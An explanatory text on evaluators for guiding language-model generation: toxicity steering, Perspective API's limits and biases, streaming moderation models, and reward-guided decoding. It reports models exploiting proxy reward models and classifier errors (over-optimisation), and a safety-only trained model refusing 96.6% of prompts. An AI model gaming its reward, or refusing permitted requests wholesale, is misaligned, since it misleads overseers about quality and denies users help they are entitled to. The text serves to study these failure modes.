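An evaluator can be quick to write when the goal is already precisely defined. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but they took their problems from the mathematical literature, where others had already defined success. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

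Exact checks depend on whether somebody can specify success, which has little to do with how hard success is to achieve. It took 56 years to reduce the number of multiplications used to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices from 49 to 48, but a program can check the new method with simple algebra. Most people can write a decent thank-you note in five minutes, but nobody knows how to write an `evaluate` function that reliably separates warm notes from stiff ones.

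## Toxicity, from word lists to value models

The simplest rule against toxic text is a list of banned words. Before the generator picks each token, a program sets the probability of every listed word to zero. Like the rule against repeated digits in Sudoku, this rule is safe to apply to unfinished text, because a draft that contains a banned word will still contain it at the end. But toxicity depends on the meaning of the text, which the rule doesn't check.

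Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how much a word list helps. They took 100,000 sentences from the web, gave the first half of each to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had it write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average of each prompt's highest score.

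| Method | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Word list | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.32 |

PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the generator's internal state as it writes. It took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone, so Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt, which by itself tends to lower the highest toxicity score. The word list had little effect, reducing the share of toxic prompts for which GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation from 88% to 81%.

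Blocking a list of words causes two kinds of error. If the list includes "kill", the model can't explain how to kill a Python process. But it can still write "I'm sure this was the best you could manage", because each word in that insult is harmless on its own. A longer list catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent sentences.

### Steering with a classifier

A classifier can score a whole sentence, so it may catch a polite insult. Several methods use a classifier, or something like one, to steer a language model during generation. For each possible next token, GeDi estimates how likely the text would be to count as non-toxic if that token were added. It raises this estimate to a power that sets the strength of the steering, then multiplies the token's probability by the result. The estimate comes from a small language model that predicts the next token twice, once as if the text were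 toxic and once as if it were not.

DExperts uses two small language models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. If they give a token the probabilities p⁻ and p⁺, and the generator gives it p, the new probability is proportional to

p × (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

Suppose the generator gives "idiot" a probability of 0.08 and "engineer" 0.02. The non-toxic model gives "idiot" a quarter of the probability that the toxic model does, and both models give "engineer" the same probability. With α = 2, the weight of "idiot" falls to 0.08 × (1/4)² = 0.005 while that of "engineer" stays at 0.02, so "engineer" goes from a quarter as likely as "idiot" to four times as likely.

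PPL-MCTS builds a search tree and scores its states with an ordinary text classifier. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) object in *Don't throw away your value model!* that such classifiers are not meant for partial text.

One reason is that a cut-off text can look unlike anything in the classifier's training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) noticed that stopping after a fixed number of tokens can cut a word short and wrongly trigger a classifier, as when only the first three letters of "assistant" remain. They also found that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that classifier scores tended to agree better with human ratings on longer continuations.

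A classifier can also judge the text so far correctly and still mislead the search. Gehman and colleagues found harmless-looking prompts that led every model they tested to write something toxic. Some of these prompts contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of". "He's full of" is not toxic, so a low score is correct for the text so far. But the search needs the expected score of the finished text, which is 0.39 if 40% of the generator's endings would score 0.9 and the rest 0.05.

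Labelling each beginning with the verdict on the finished text doesn't fully solve this. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method marks openings like "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they come from an unsafe answer. With enough examples the labels should average out, since safe answers also start with "The", but each label provides only as much information as a single rollout.

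### When one sentence settles it

Toxicity is nevertheless easier to judge in an unfinished text than most goals. A threat in the second sentence usually makes the whole text unacceptable, whatever follows, whereas the quality of a story depends on more than one sentence. Tests of moderation models often rely on this. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, a response counts as unsafe if the moderation model flags it at any point.

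Later words can change what earlier ones mean. "Girls can't do maths" is an insulting generalisation on its own, but it becomes part of a rebuttal in "'Girls can't do maths,' my teacher told me, the year I won the regional prize." A search that discarded the draft at the closing quotation mark would never reach the rest of the sentence. A toxic-looking span is therefore weaker grounds for discarding a draft than a repeated digit in Sudoku, which no later move can fix.

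Perspective API had trouble with such cases even when the text was complete. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the API labelled counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) as hateful. The API also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a rebuttal after that point did not affect the score.

### The model that developers throw away

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, trains a policy and a value model that can score unfinished text, but developers usually keep only the policy. Liu and colleagues kept both and used the value model to guide MCTS, a combination they call PPO-MCTS.

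The value model has two advantages over an ordinary classifier. It was trained on unfinished text, and its predictions are specific to the policy that will write the rest. Park and colleagues found that evaluators usually lack information about that policy.

In the toxicity experiment, the policy was a version of GPT-2, and Perspective API supplied the reward during training. The reward for the finished text came at the last token. Every token also carried a penalty of β log(p / p₀), where p is the policy's probability for the token, p₀ is the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from ordinary language to get a higher reward. The value model therefore predicted the final reward minus the penalties still to come.

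Before writing each token, PPO-MCTS runs a fixed number of simulations, 20 in this experiment. Each has four stages.

*Select.* The search starts from the current text and moves down the tree. At each state s, it follows the token a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × p(a|s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of adding the token, p(a|s) is the policy's probability for it, and N(s) and N(s′) are the numbers of visits to the current state and to the state that the token leads to. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for tokens that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried.

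*Expand.* When the search reaches an unexplored state, it adds the policy's most probable next tokens as new branches, again 20 in this experiment.

*Evaluate.* The value model scores the state. There is no rollout, which saves the cost of writing an ending every time.

In the backup step, the search carries the score back towards the root, adding one visit to each state on the path and updating the averages. The value of a state becomes the average of its branches' Q values, weighted by visits.

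### One choice between two tokens

Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited the current state 16 times. Token A has a Q of 0.2, a probability of 0.6 and 11 visits. Token B has a Q of 0.8, a probability of 0.1 and 4 visits. Since √16 = 4, the scores are

A: 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.40

B: 0.8 + 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.88

The search follows B. The policy preferred A by six to one, so A got most of the early visits, but what the search found below B now outweighs that preference. If the Q values stay the same, the search will visit B about 130 more times before returning to A.

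However, PPO-MCTS chooses which token to write by visit count. If the simulations ended here and it sampled in proportion to visits, it would write A with a probability of 11/15, or 73%. B needs eight more visits to overtake A. With too few simulations, the search can therefore find the better token and still write the other one.

Liu and colleagues had to change the standard algorithm so that each new branch starts with its parent's value rather than a Q of zero. Values from PPO can be in the tens, so if new branches started at zero, the first branch with a value of 10 would outscore every untried branch, and the search would hardly explore. On a task that required positive continuations of negative prompts, starting from zero instead lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 78.8% and made the continuations much more repetitive.

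### A third less toxic, according to Perspective

The main toxicity test used Gehman and colleagues' measure, the highest Perspective score among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Plain sampling from the trained policy gave 0.188, best-of-n gave 0.178, and PPO-MCTS gave 0.124. Fluency and variety stayed about the same. By a simple estimate, the search takes 40 times as long as plain sampling, although reusing parts of the tree for the next token can save some of that time.

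The comparison with best-of-n is less impressive than it looks because best-of-n chose among 20 finished continuations using the value model, and PPO doesn't train that model's score for a finished text to match the reward. On the positive-sentiment task, choosing this way succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 52.4% for plain sampling and 72.2% for best-of-n using the reward model. Best-of-n with a suitable evaluator might well have beaten 0.178 on toxicity too.

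To test whether the search needed the value model, Liu and colleagues replaced it with the reward model, which had learned to score finished text. They did this for sentiment and dialogue but not for toxicity. On positive sentiment, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 81.0% and the text became less fluent, but search with the reward model still achieved most of the improvement over plain sampling.

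The reverse test kept the value model but removed the tree, so the model's scores directly determined each token. This succeeded only 62.5% of the time. Much longer PPO training reached 86.3% without search, but the text was less fluent.

The fourth task, after toxicity, sentiment and a test of useful background knowledge, was to write helpful and harmless replies in a dialogue. The average reward rose only from 1.72 to 1.75, and the win rate in human comparisons rose by 5 percentage points. When the reward model guided the search, the average reward was 1.70, slightly lower than with no search.

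The two tasks use different scales, so the gain on dialogue can't be compared directly with the gain on toxicity. But a smaller gain on dialogue would make sense. A continuation in the toxicity test had at most 20 tokens, and a single word could make it toxic. A dialogue reply could have 256 tokens, and its helpfulness usually depends on the whole reply.

### Perspective grading its own lesson

In the toxicity experiment, the policy learned from Perspective scores, the value model learned to predict them, and Perspective graded the result. A lower score could therefore mean that the text was less toxic or that it exploited Perspective's mistakes.

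Crowdworkers provided an independent check by comparing 200 pairs of continuations. They judged PPO-MCTS less toxic in 27% of pairs and plain sampling less toxic in 19%, and found no clear difference in most pairs. If each pair counts once, that is 54 pairs to 38, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The ratings favor PPO-MCTS, as Perspective's scores do, but they are much weaker evidence than a one-third reduction suggests.

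How far the scores can be trusted depends partly on what they measure. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The score is meant to express the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not its severity, so a text scoring 0.7 is not necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.5. When Gehman and colleagues judged texts themselves, they agreed with Perspective 88% of the time on 100 human-written documents and 80% of the time on 100 texts by GPT-2.

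Gehman and colleagues treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised it on data in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one on such data. In text that is only 1% toxic, the same score gives odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. So as a method makes toxic text rarer, a text with a high score becomes less likely to be toxic. The same arithmetic applied to mathematics, where if right steps are rare, most of the steps an evaluator accepts can be wrong.

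Welbl and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They tried filtering a model's training data, filtering its output, using PPLM, and combining these methods. Human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods worked. But after the strongest interventions, human raters judged that most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 were not toxic.

### Safe by leaving people out

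The false alarms were uneven. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues also found that the original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well. Filtering the training data made its predictions worse for both, but more so for text about women. It also worsened predictions of African-American English more than predictions of what they call White-aligned English.

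*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces the same kind of harm to the labelled data. In toxicity datasets, the toxic label is correlated with African-American English and with mentions of minorities, so classifiers learn to treat both as signs of toxicity. An evaluator that gives every draft with a gay character a lower score damages a search in the same way as the judge that favours ornate prose.

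Loss per token can miss this. It measures how badly a model predicts real text, and researchers often use it to check whether a model has deteriorated. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's outputs, it can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. For a filter that accepts at least a quarter and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.014. The limit holds even if the filter's classifier flags every text that mentions a female actor, so a small rise in loss is not evidence that a filter is fair.

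Automatic scores can also exaggerate a gap between groups. After filtering, Perspective flagged toxic continuations more often for prompts in African-American English (22%) than for the other prompts (14%). Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both.

### The scores that changed afterwards

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that rescoring the prompts collected by Gehman and colleagues changed around 10,000 from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring the same outputs from 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark, also changed the models' ranking by toxicity.

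This makes it risky to compare a new method's scores with figures from an older paper, because the new method may look better only because the classifier is newer. Drift is less of a concern among the three figures from Liu and colleagues, which come from one study. Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the measurement. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can keep examining them.

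### Moderating text as it appears

Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so companies now need to judge partial text whether or not they use search. Their moderation models cover rudeness and other harms, such as instructions for violence or crime. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team, describes a moderation model with one version that reads complete responses and a streaming version that labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe.

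To train the streaming version, the team had to find the token at which each unsafe response became unsafe. Several language models continued the response from each token, and the full-text version classified the continuations. A token was a candidate if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial. But some models tend to write harmful endings whatever the beginning, so a large language model also judged only the text up to that token. The first token to pass both checks became the boundary, and every token after it got the response's label. The boundary therefore marks text that has already broken the policy. In the terms used for Sudoku, the streaming version learns validity, even though the team used rollouts to find the labels.

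The streaming version was slightly less accurate than the full-text version, with an F1 score about two points lower. F1, the usual measure, combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of unsafe responses that trigger an alarm. In about 86% of 813 unsafe responses, the streaming version's first alarm came in the sentence that human annotators had marked. On responses that included a model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, it caught about 67% of the unsafe content within 128 tokens.

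If a moderation model raises an alarm at the first suspicious token and wrongly flags one safe token in a thousand, independently of the others, it will raise a false alarm in 39% of safe 500-token responses. The streaming version therefore requires two suspicious tokens in a row. This would almost eliminate false alarms if errors were independent, but neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so their errors probably occur together. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks at the end of each sentence, which avoids judging half a word and takes far fewer checks, but a harmful sentence is complete before it can be caught.

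Detailed labels are also expensive. *Kelp* (2025), another streaming system, is trained only on labels for whole responses. In its developers' tests, it had a higher F1 than the streaming version of Qwen3Guard on most datasets.

### Predicting harm before it happens

Kavumba and colleagues train their StreamGuard model to predict how harmful the finished response will be, so its target is V(s) with harm in place of reward. Given a text that begins "To build a bomb, first you must", a model that detects where text becomes unsafe may not flag anything yet, while StreamGuard should already give a high score.

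For each partial response in its training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and the full-text version of Qwen3Guard scored all 16. The average of those scores became the training target. The table compares the resulting 8-billion-parameter model with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard of the same size.

| | Qwen3Guard, streaming | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on responses | 80.4 | 81.9 |
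| Alarm by the end of the first unsafe sentence | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Unsafe responses missed | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| False alarms on safe but suspicious-looking responses | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The improvements are modest but consistent. Decisions took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the moderation model, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters needs about 10 milliseconds to write a token. The timing test gives little information about responses that start well and turn harmful later, because in 91% of its examples the first sentence of the response is already unsafe.

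The way Kavumba and colleagues combined the 16 scores mattered more than most other choices. When they used the highest score instead of the average, the share of missed responses fell to 3.8%, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. One harmful continuation was then enough to give a beginning a high score, just as one correct ending was enough for a positive hard label in Math-Shepherd. The choice of model to write the continuations also mattered. StreamGuard raised an alarm in time for 93.8% of the unsafe responses when one Llama model wrote all the continuations, and for 85.9% when one Qwen model did.

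Policies still differ on which texts count as unsafe, and the Qwen team tries to deal with this by adding a "controversial" label. The same model can score very well or only moderately depending on whose definition it has to match. When the 8-billion-parameter full-text version treated controversial prompts as unsafe, its F1 was 91.4 on the Aegis benchmark and 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. When it treated them as safe, the scores were 76.0 and 81.3.

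### Going back forty tokens

A streaming moderator can trigger another attempt instead of just stopping a response. The Qwen team put its moderator into CARE, a system that holds back the latest 40 tokens. If the moderator flags unsafe text, CARE removes it and has the language model try again, up to five times. This is backtracking with a learned evaluator in place of Long's Sudoku checker.

When a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters generated the responses, the share judged safe by a large Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The share judged safe by WildGuard, a separate moderation model, rose from 64.7% to 95.7%. The improvement was large by both measures, but they differed by 17 points on how safe the original responses were. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. Quality scores also rose in this test.

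The team also used the full-text version to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. When safety was the only goal, WildGuard rated 100% of the trained model's responses safe, but its refusal rate had risen from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so many of those refusals were reasonable. Still, a model trained with an added reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing refused only 5.3% of the time, and WildGuard rated 98.1% of its responses safe. The other judge rated 86.5% of that model's responses safe, compared with 99.7% for the model trained only for safety.

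## Helpfulness, and reward models applied to half-written replies

Nobody has written a rule or answer key that separates helpful replies from unhelpful ones. But people can usually tell which of two replies they prefer, and a preference reward model trained on many such choices can score a reply. This is enough for best-of-n, which compares only finished replies. A search also has to score unfinished replies, but the people who made the choices read only complete ones.

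### What a preference score measures

Most preference reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

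The formula uses only the difference between two scores. If the model added 5 to the score of every reply, its predictions would stay the same. A score of 0 therefore has no particular meaning, and a 20% higher score doesn't mean the reply is 20% better.

The training comparisons also include only finished replies, so although the model will output a number for half a reply, nothing in its training determines what that number should be. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model can fit the comparisons perfectly and still give unfinished replies arbitrary scores. In their extreme example, every unfinished reply scores 0 and the real score appears only at the last token, so a search would have no guidance until the reply was finished.

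The proof describes an extreme case that the training permits but real networks are unlikely to reach. A reward model is more likely to fail by scoring a half-written reply as if it were finished.

Suppose someone asks how to get a stain out of a shirt, and the reply opens with "What caused the stain?" The finished reply scores 0 if it stops there, 2 if it goes on to give advice for wine, oil and ink, and −1 if it asks two more questions. If the generator writes these endings with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the opening has a V(s) of 0.8. Another opening, "Soak it in cold water", scores 0.5 on average once finished, so the question is the better opening. But a reward model that treats the question as a complete reply gives it 0, and the search discards it.

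With a weaker generator, the search should discard it. If the probabilities were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, V(s) would be −0.4. One published example of such a generator is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that replied to a request for help with a Christmas light show by asking three times how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect.

### Scoring the beginning anyway

That example comes from Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, who used an ordinary reward model to steer the generator token by token. At each position, their method takes the generator's most probable tokens and chooses the one with the highest value of

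log p(v) + w × r(text so far + v)

Here p(v) is the generator's probability for token v, r is the reward model's score, and w sets how strongly the reward steers the choice of token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and another 0.2. The difference in log p is 0.92, so with w = 1.5 the less probable token scores higher if its reward is at least 0.62 higher.

The main test used the Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which crowdworkers chose between pairs of replies. The generator was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred replies, and replies had at most 128 tokens. The reward model scored the preferred reply higher in 74.6% of held-out pairs. With w = 1.5 and ten candidate tokens, the average reward was 19.56% higher than when the generator always wrote its most probable token.

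The percentage improvement depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scale. The average reward with steering was 6.87, which implies a baseline of about 5.75. Subtracting 5 from every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged but turn the same improvement into about 150%. The reward model that steered the replies also graded them.

In a separate check on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the steered reply as better than or equal to the baseline in 64.3% of comparisons, but as better than or equal to ordinary random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens in only 54.3%. The steered reply lost the other 45.7% of comparisons with random sampling, so if more than about 9% of them were ties, it lost more often than it won.

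Increasing w gives the reward more weight, but the average reward rose with w only up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole reply. This would happen if the score of a reply's beginning poorly predicted the score of the finished text.

The method does avoid training that takes a lot of compute. On a second preference dataset, with a generator of 1.3 billion parameters, it reached an average reward of 5.98, compared with 5.88 for a model trained by PPO. A slightly larger generator took about 1.9 times as long per reply with steering as without.

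### Training on beginnings

Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry formula but train the reward model on unfinished replies too. They cut both replies in a pair after the same number of tokens and label the beginning of the preferred reply as the preferred beginning. For beginnings of length i, the loss to minimise is

−log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(first i tokens of winner) − r(first i tokens of loser)))]

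Nobody compared the beginnings, and many of these labels are arbitrary because the losing reply may have had the better first sentence. But the errors average out over enough pairs. Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two beginnings' scores gives the probability that a reply with the first beginning beats a reply with the second.

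That is close to what a search needs, but the probability describes the replies in the preference dataset. Whoever wrote those replies may be much better at following up a clarifying question than the generator that has to finish this reply.

The steering isn't exactly equivalent to training the generator on the same rewards either. To calculate how that trained model would choose its next token, the search would have to add up the probabilities of all possible endings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to write, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ endings. Rashid and colleagues show that their shortcut amounts to a ratio between two separately optimised models, one for beginnings of i tokens and one for beginnings a token shorter. They accept this discrepancy so that the method runs in reasonable time.

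### Predicting the final score

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a scorer to predict V(s) itself, the average reward if this generator finishes the reply. They start from an objective for each token:

λ × (expected gain in final reward) − (KL divergence from the original generator)

KL divergence measures how far the new token probabilities have moved from the old ones, and a larger λ allows more movement for the same gain in reward. The best solution multiplies each token's old probability by e^(λV), where V is the value of the text with that token added. Taking logarithms gives the ARGS rule with V in place of r, so the methods differ mainly in the score they add.

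There are two ways to train the scorer. In the first, which Mudgal and colleagues adapted from an earlier method called FUDGE, the generator writes complete replies and an ordinary reward model scores them. The scorer then learns to predict the final reward from every beginning of each reply, by minimising

½ Σ (V(first t tokens) − r(finished reply))²

where the sum runs over all lengths t. Squared error is smallest at the average. If a beginning led to final scores of 2, 2 and −1, the best prediction is 1, so with enough replies the scorer approaches V(s).

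The second way, CD-Q, trains the scorer to match its own average prediction one token later, weighted by the generator's probabilities for each possible next token. At the end of the reply, the target is the actual reward. CD-Q can learn from replies that another model wrote, because the target still uses the generator's probabilities. Mendes and Ritter's self-taught lookahead works similarly on Game of 24, but it uses the best next state instead of the average.

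A search can apply the scorer to every token or to blocks of tokens. In the block version, the generator writes K alternatives of M tokens each, the search keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and the generator continues from there. The user can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-n shows nothing until all n replies are complete.

Mudgal and colleagues tested the method with a small PaLM 2 model on reply length, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summaries of Reddit posts. They report that the block version matched the reward of best-of-K with as little as a tenth of the candidates, and that a scorer improved a generator it had not been trained for. Rashid and colleagues object that a new generator needs new rollouts and a retrained scorer. Both claims could be true, because a scorer may still rank tokens usefully even when its predictions don't match the new generator's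 average reward.

### Ten complete replies against one guided reply

Rashid and colleagues compared all three kinds of steering on the same tasks. They used GPT-2 large to generate summaries, Llama-2-7B for the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and Zephyr-7B for UltraFeedback, a set of more varied instructions. The table gives average rewards over 100 samples. Full-reply reward models produced these scores, rather than the one trained on beginnings, to reduce the problem of scoring replies with the same model that steered them. DPO trains the generator directly on preference pairs, without a reward model.

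| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Reward model trained on beginnings | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training the reward model on partial replies clearly improved on ARGS for summaries, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries 73% of the time. On dialogue, the two methods' averages differed by 0.09, less than the standard error of either. Controlled Decoding did worst of the three methods, but Rashid and colleagues tested its FUDGE version, and the claim that Controlled Decoding needs a tenth of the candidates is about block selection.

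Best-of-10 was far ahead on dialogue and UltraFeedback without scoring any unfinished text. Part of its lead may come from how the replies were graded, since it selects directly for a reward model's score. The gap on dialogue was smaller when GPT-4 judged the replies. Those guided by the model trained on beginnings won 36% of comparisons with best-of-10, tied 11% and lost 53%.

The comparison also gives best-of-10 much more computation, ten times that of a single reply. The guided search on dialogue needs only about 1.5 times that of a single reply, because its reward model is a twentieth of the generator's size. With that much computation, best-of-n could barely generate a second reply. With the smaller GPT-2 generator, guided search took 5.3 times the computation of a single reply.

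### A value model for chess and conversation

In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) used one search framework, TS-LLM, for both tasks with exact answers and preference-based text. TS-LLM borrows from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which uses a learned value function to score unfinished games during search.

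The value model learns from complete attempts by the generator. For each state sₜ along an attempt, it minimises

Σ (v(sₜ) − zₜ)²

where zₜ is the target value. On the arithmetic, logic and Game of 24 tasks, every state in a correct attempt has the target 1 and every state in a wrong one has −1. If a fraction p of attempts from a state succeed, the ideal prediction is therefore 2p − 1. The state from which 14 of 20 rollouts succeeded would get 0.4.

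For preference-based text, the generator was a version of GPT-2 with 125 million parameters. It wrote 50 replies to each of 30,000 prompts, and an existing reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, scored them. For chess endgames, Feng and colleagues reused a value model that other researchers had trained with PPO.

The maximum depth of the tree ranged from 4 steps in Game of 24 to 64 in the preference task, with chess at 50 moves. In Tree of Thoughts it was at most 10. But each step in the preference task is one token, so the deepest tree covers only a few sentences of text.

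The first comparison tested the learned values against prompted ones in a search that followed a single path. With a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as generator, the search solved 45.8% of grade-school arithmetic problems when GPT-3.5 was the prompted evaluator and 52.5% when the learned value model was. On the hardest Game of 24 puzzles, it solved 21.0% with GPT-3.5 and 64.8% with the learned model. The learned model is far smaller than GPT-3.5, but it had trained on about 1,000 puzzles with known outcomes, and on attempts by the same generator. When GPT-3.5 proposed the steps, the learned evaluator had a smaller lead, scoring 74.0% against 72.7% on arithmetic and 19.1% against 15.5% on Game of 24.

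The next table compares two searches guided by learned values against a single answer and against re-ranking by a reward model. The greedy search always takes the state with the highest value. The AlphaZero-style MCTS runs five or ten simulations before each step and also uses the generator's probabilities. Re-ranking used roughly as much generation as the searches, or more.

| Task | Maximum depth | One answer | Greedy value search | AlphaZero-style MCTS | Re-ranking |
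|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 4 | 12.7% | 64.8% | 63.3% | 50.6% |
| Arithmetic | 8 | 41.4% | 52.5% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Logic | 15 | 48.8% | 94.4% | 99.4% | 83.2% |
| Chess endgames, games won | 50 | 58.1% | 67.8% | 96.9% | 73.8% |
| Preference text, average reward | 64 | 0.32 | −1.30 | 2.22 | 1.52 |

On arithmetic, search had no real advantage over re-ranking when both generated the same amount of text, and re-ranking ten answers, which took about twice as much text, reached 56.4%. Feng and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method did so well. Search did better on the other tasks, but the comparison counted only generated text and left out the time spent on evaluation. In one timing test with single-token steps, the generator took 0.067 seconds to extend a state, and the separate value model took 2.02 seconds to score the results. When the two models shared most of one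 network, scoring took 0.074 seconds.

In the preference task, greedy search made the text much worse than no search did, even though the same value model helped MCTS. A likely reason is that the highest of 50 scores often goes to the token with the largest error in its favor. If 50 tokens were equally good and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the top score would overstate the token's value by about 1.1, and greedy search picks the top-scoring token at every position. MCTS looks further ahead before choosing a token, and it tends to pass over tokens to which the generator assigns low probability.

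The outputs of a search can also train the generator. After one round of this training on the preference task, the average reward without search rose from 0.39 to 1.87. PPO reached 2.53, and search with the retrained generator and value model reached 2.67. The OpenAssistant model supplied the scores for both training and evaluation, so higher scores don't necessarily mean that people would find the text more helpful.

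### When the score keeps rising and quality falls

If a reward model matches human preferences on three pairs out of four, a search still has plenty of mistakes to exploit. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published an experiment that measured this over-optimisation. Human ratings of thousands of replies would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then used best-of-n or reinforcement learning to select replies by the proxy's score, and scored the results with the gold model. As they selected more strongly for the proxy's score, that score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and eventually fell.

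For best-of-n, they fitted the gain in gold score with a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − βd), where d = √KL

α measures how much selection helps at first, β measures how quickly the proxy's errors catch up, and KL is the divergence between the selected replies and the generator's ordinary ones. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance.

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a neat upper limit. Rank all the replies that a generator might write by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random reply is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, but the best of n falls at rank u with a density of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is

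ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this limit is ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The true figure can be lower because a generator may write the same reply twice, and choosing between identical replies has no effect. The limit grows slowly, reaching only 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve peaks at a gain of 1.0 when KL is 4 nats, or about best-of-150. Best-of-16 gets 90% of that gain with about a tenth of the replies, and sampling beyond best-of-150 makes the text worse.

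Selecting during writing moves the output much further. Mudgal and colleagues multiply the limit by the number of blocks, so choosing among 16 alternatives for each of four 32-token blocks has a limit of 7.3 nats. Best-of-n would reach that limit only at about n = 4,200. This may explain how block selection gets high rewards from few candidates, but it also creates more chances for scoring errors to misdirect the search. If the invented curve applied here, the gain would be 0.87, slightly less than that of plain best-of-16. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparison to divergences below 10 nats because models show clear signs of overfitting beyond that.

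### Longer replies and other false signals

Preference reward models are well known to favor longer replies. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time. A model that learns this preference gives the longer reply a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, enough to rank it above a shorter reply that is better by 0.3. The bonus does little harm in a single comparison, but it affects every selection best-of-n makes.

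In token-by-token search, the candidates at each position have the same length, so the bias toward longer replies mainly affects the choice between stopping and continuing. A value model trained on biased rewards would learn that continuing tends to lead to a higher score. Mudgal and colleagues explicitly rewarded length in one of their tests. This is a sensible check of the steering because a program can count tokens exactly, but it doesn't measure whether anyone wanted a longer reply.

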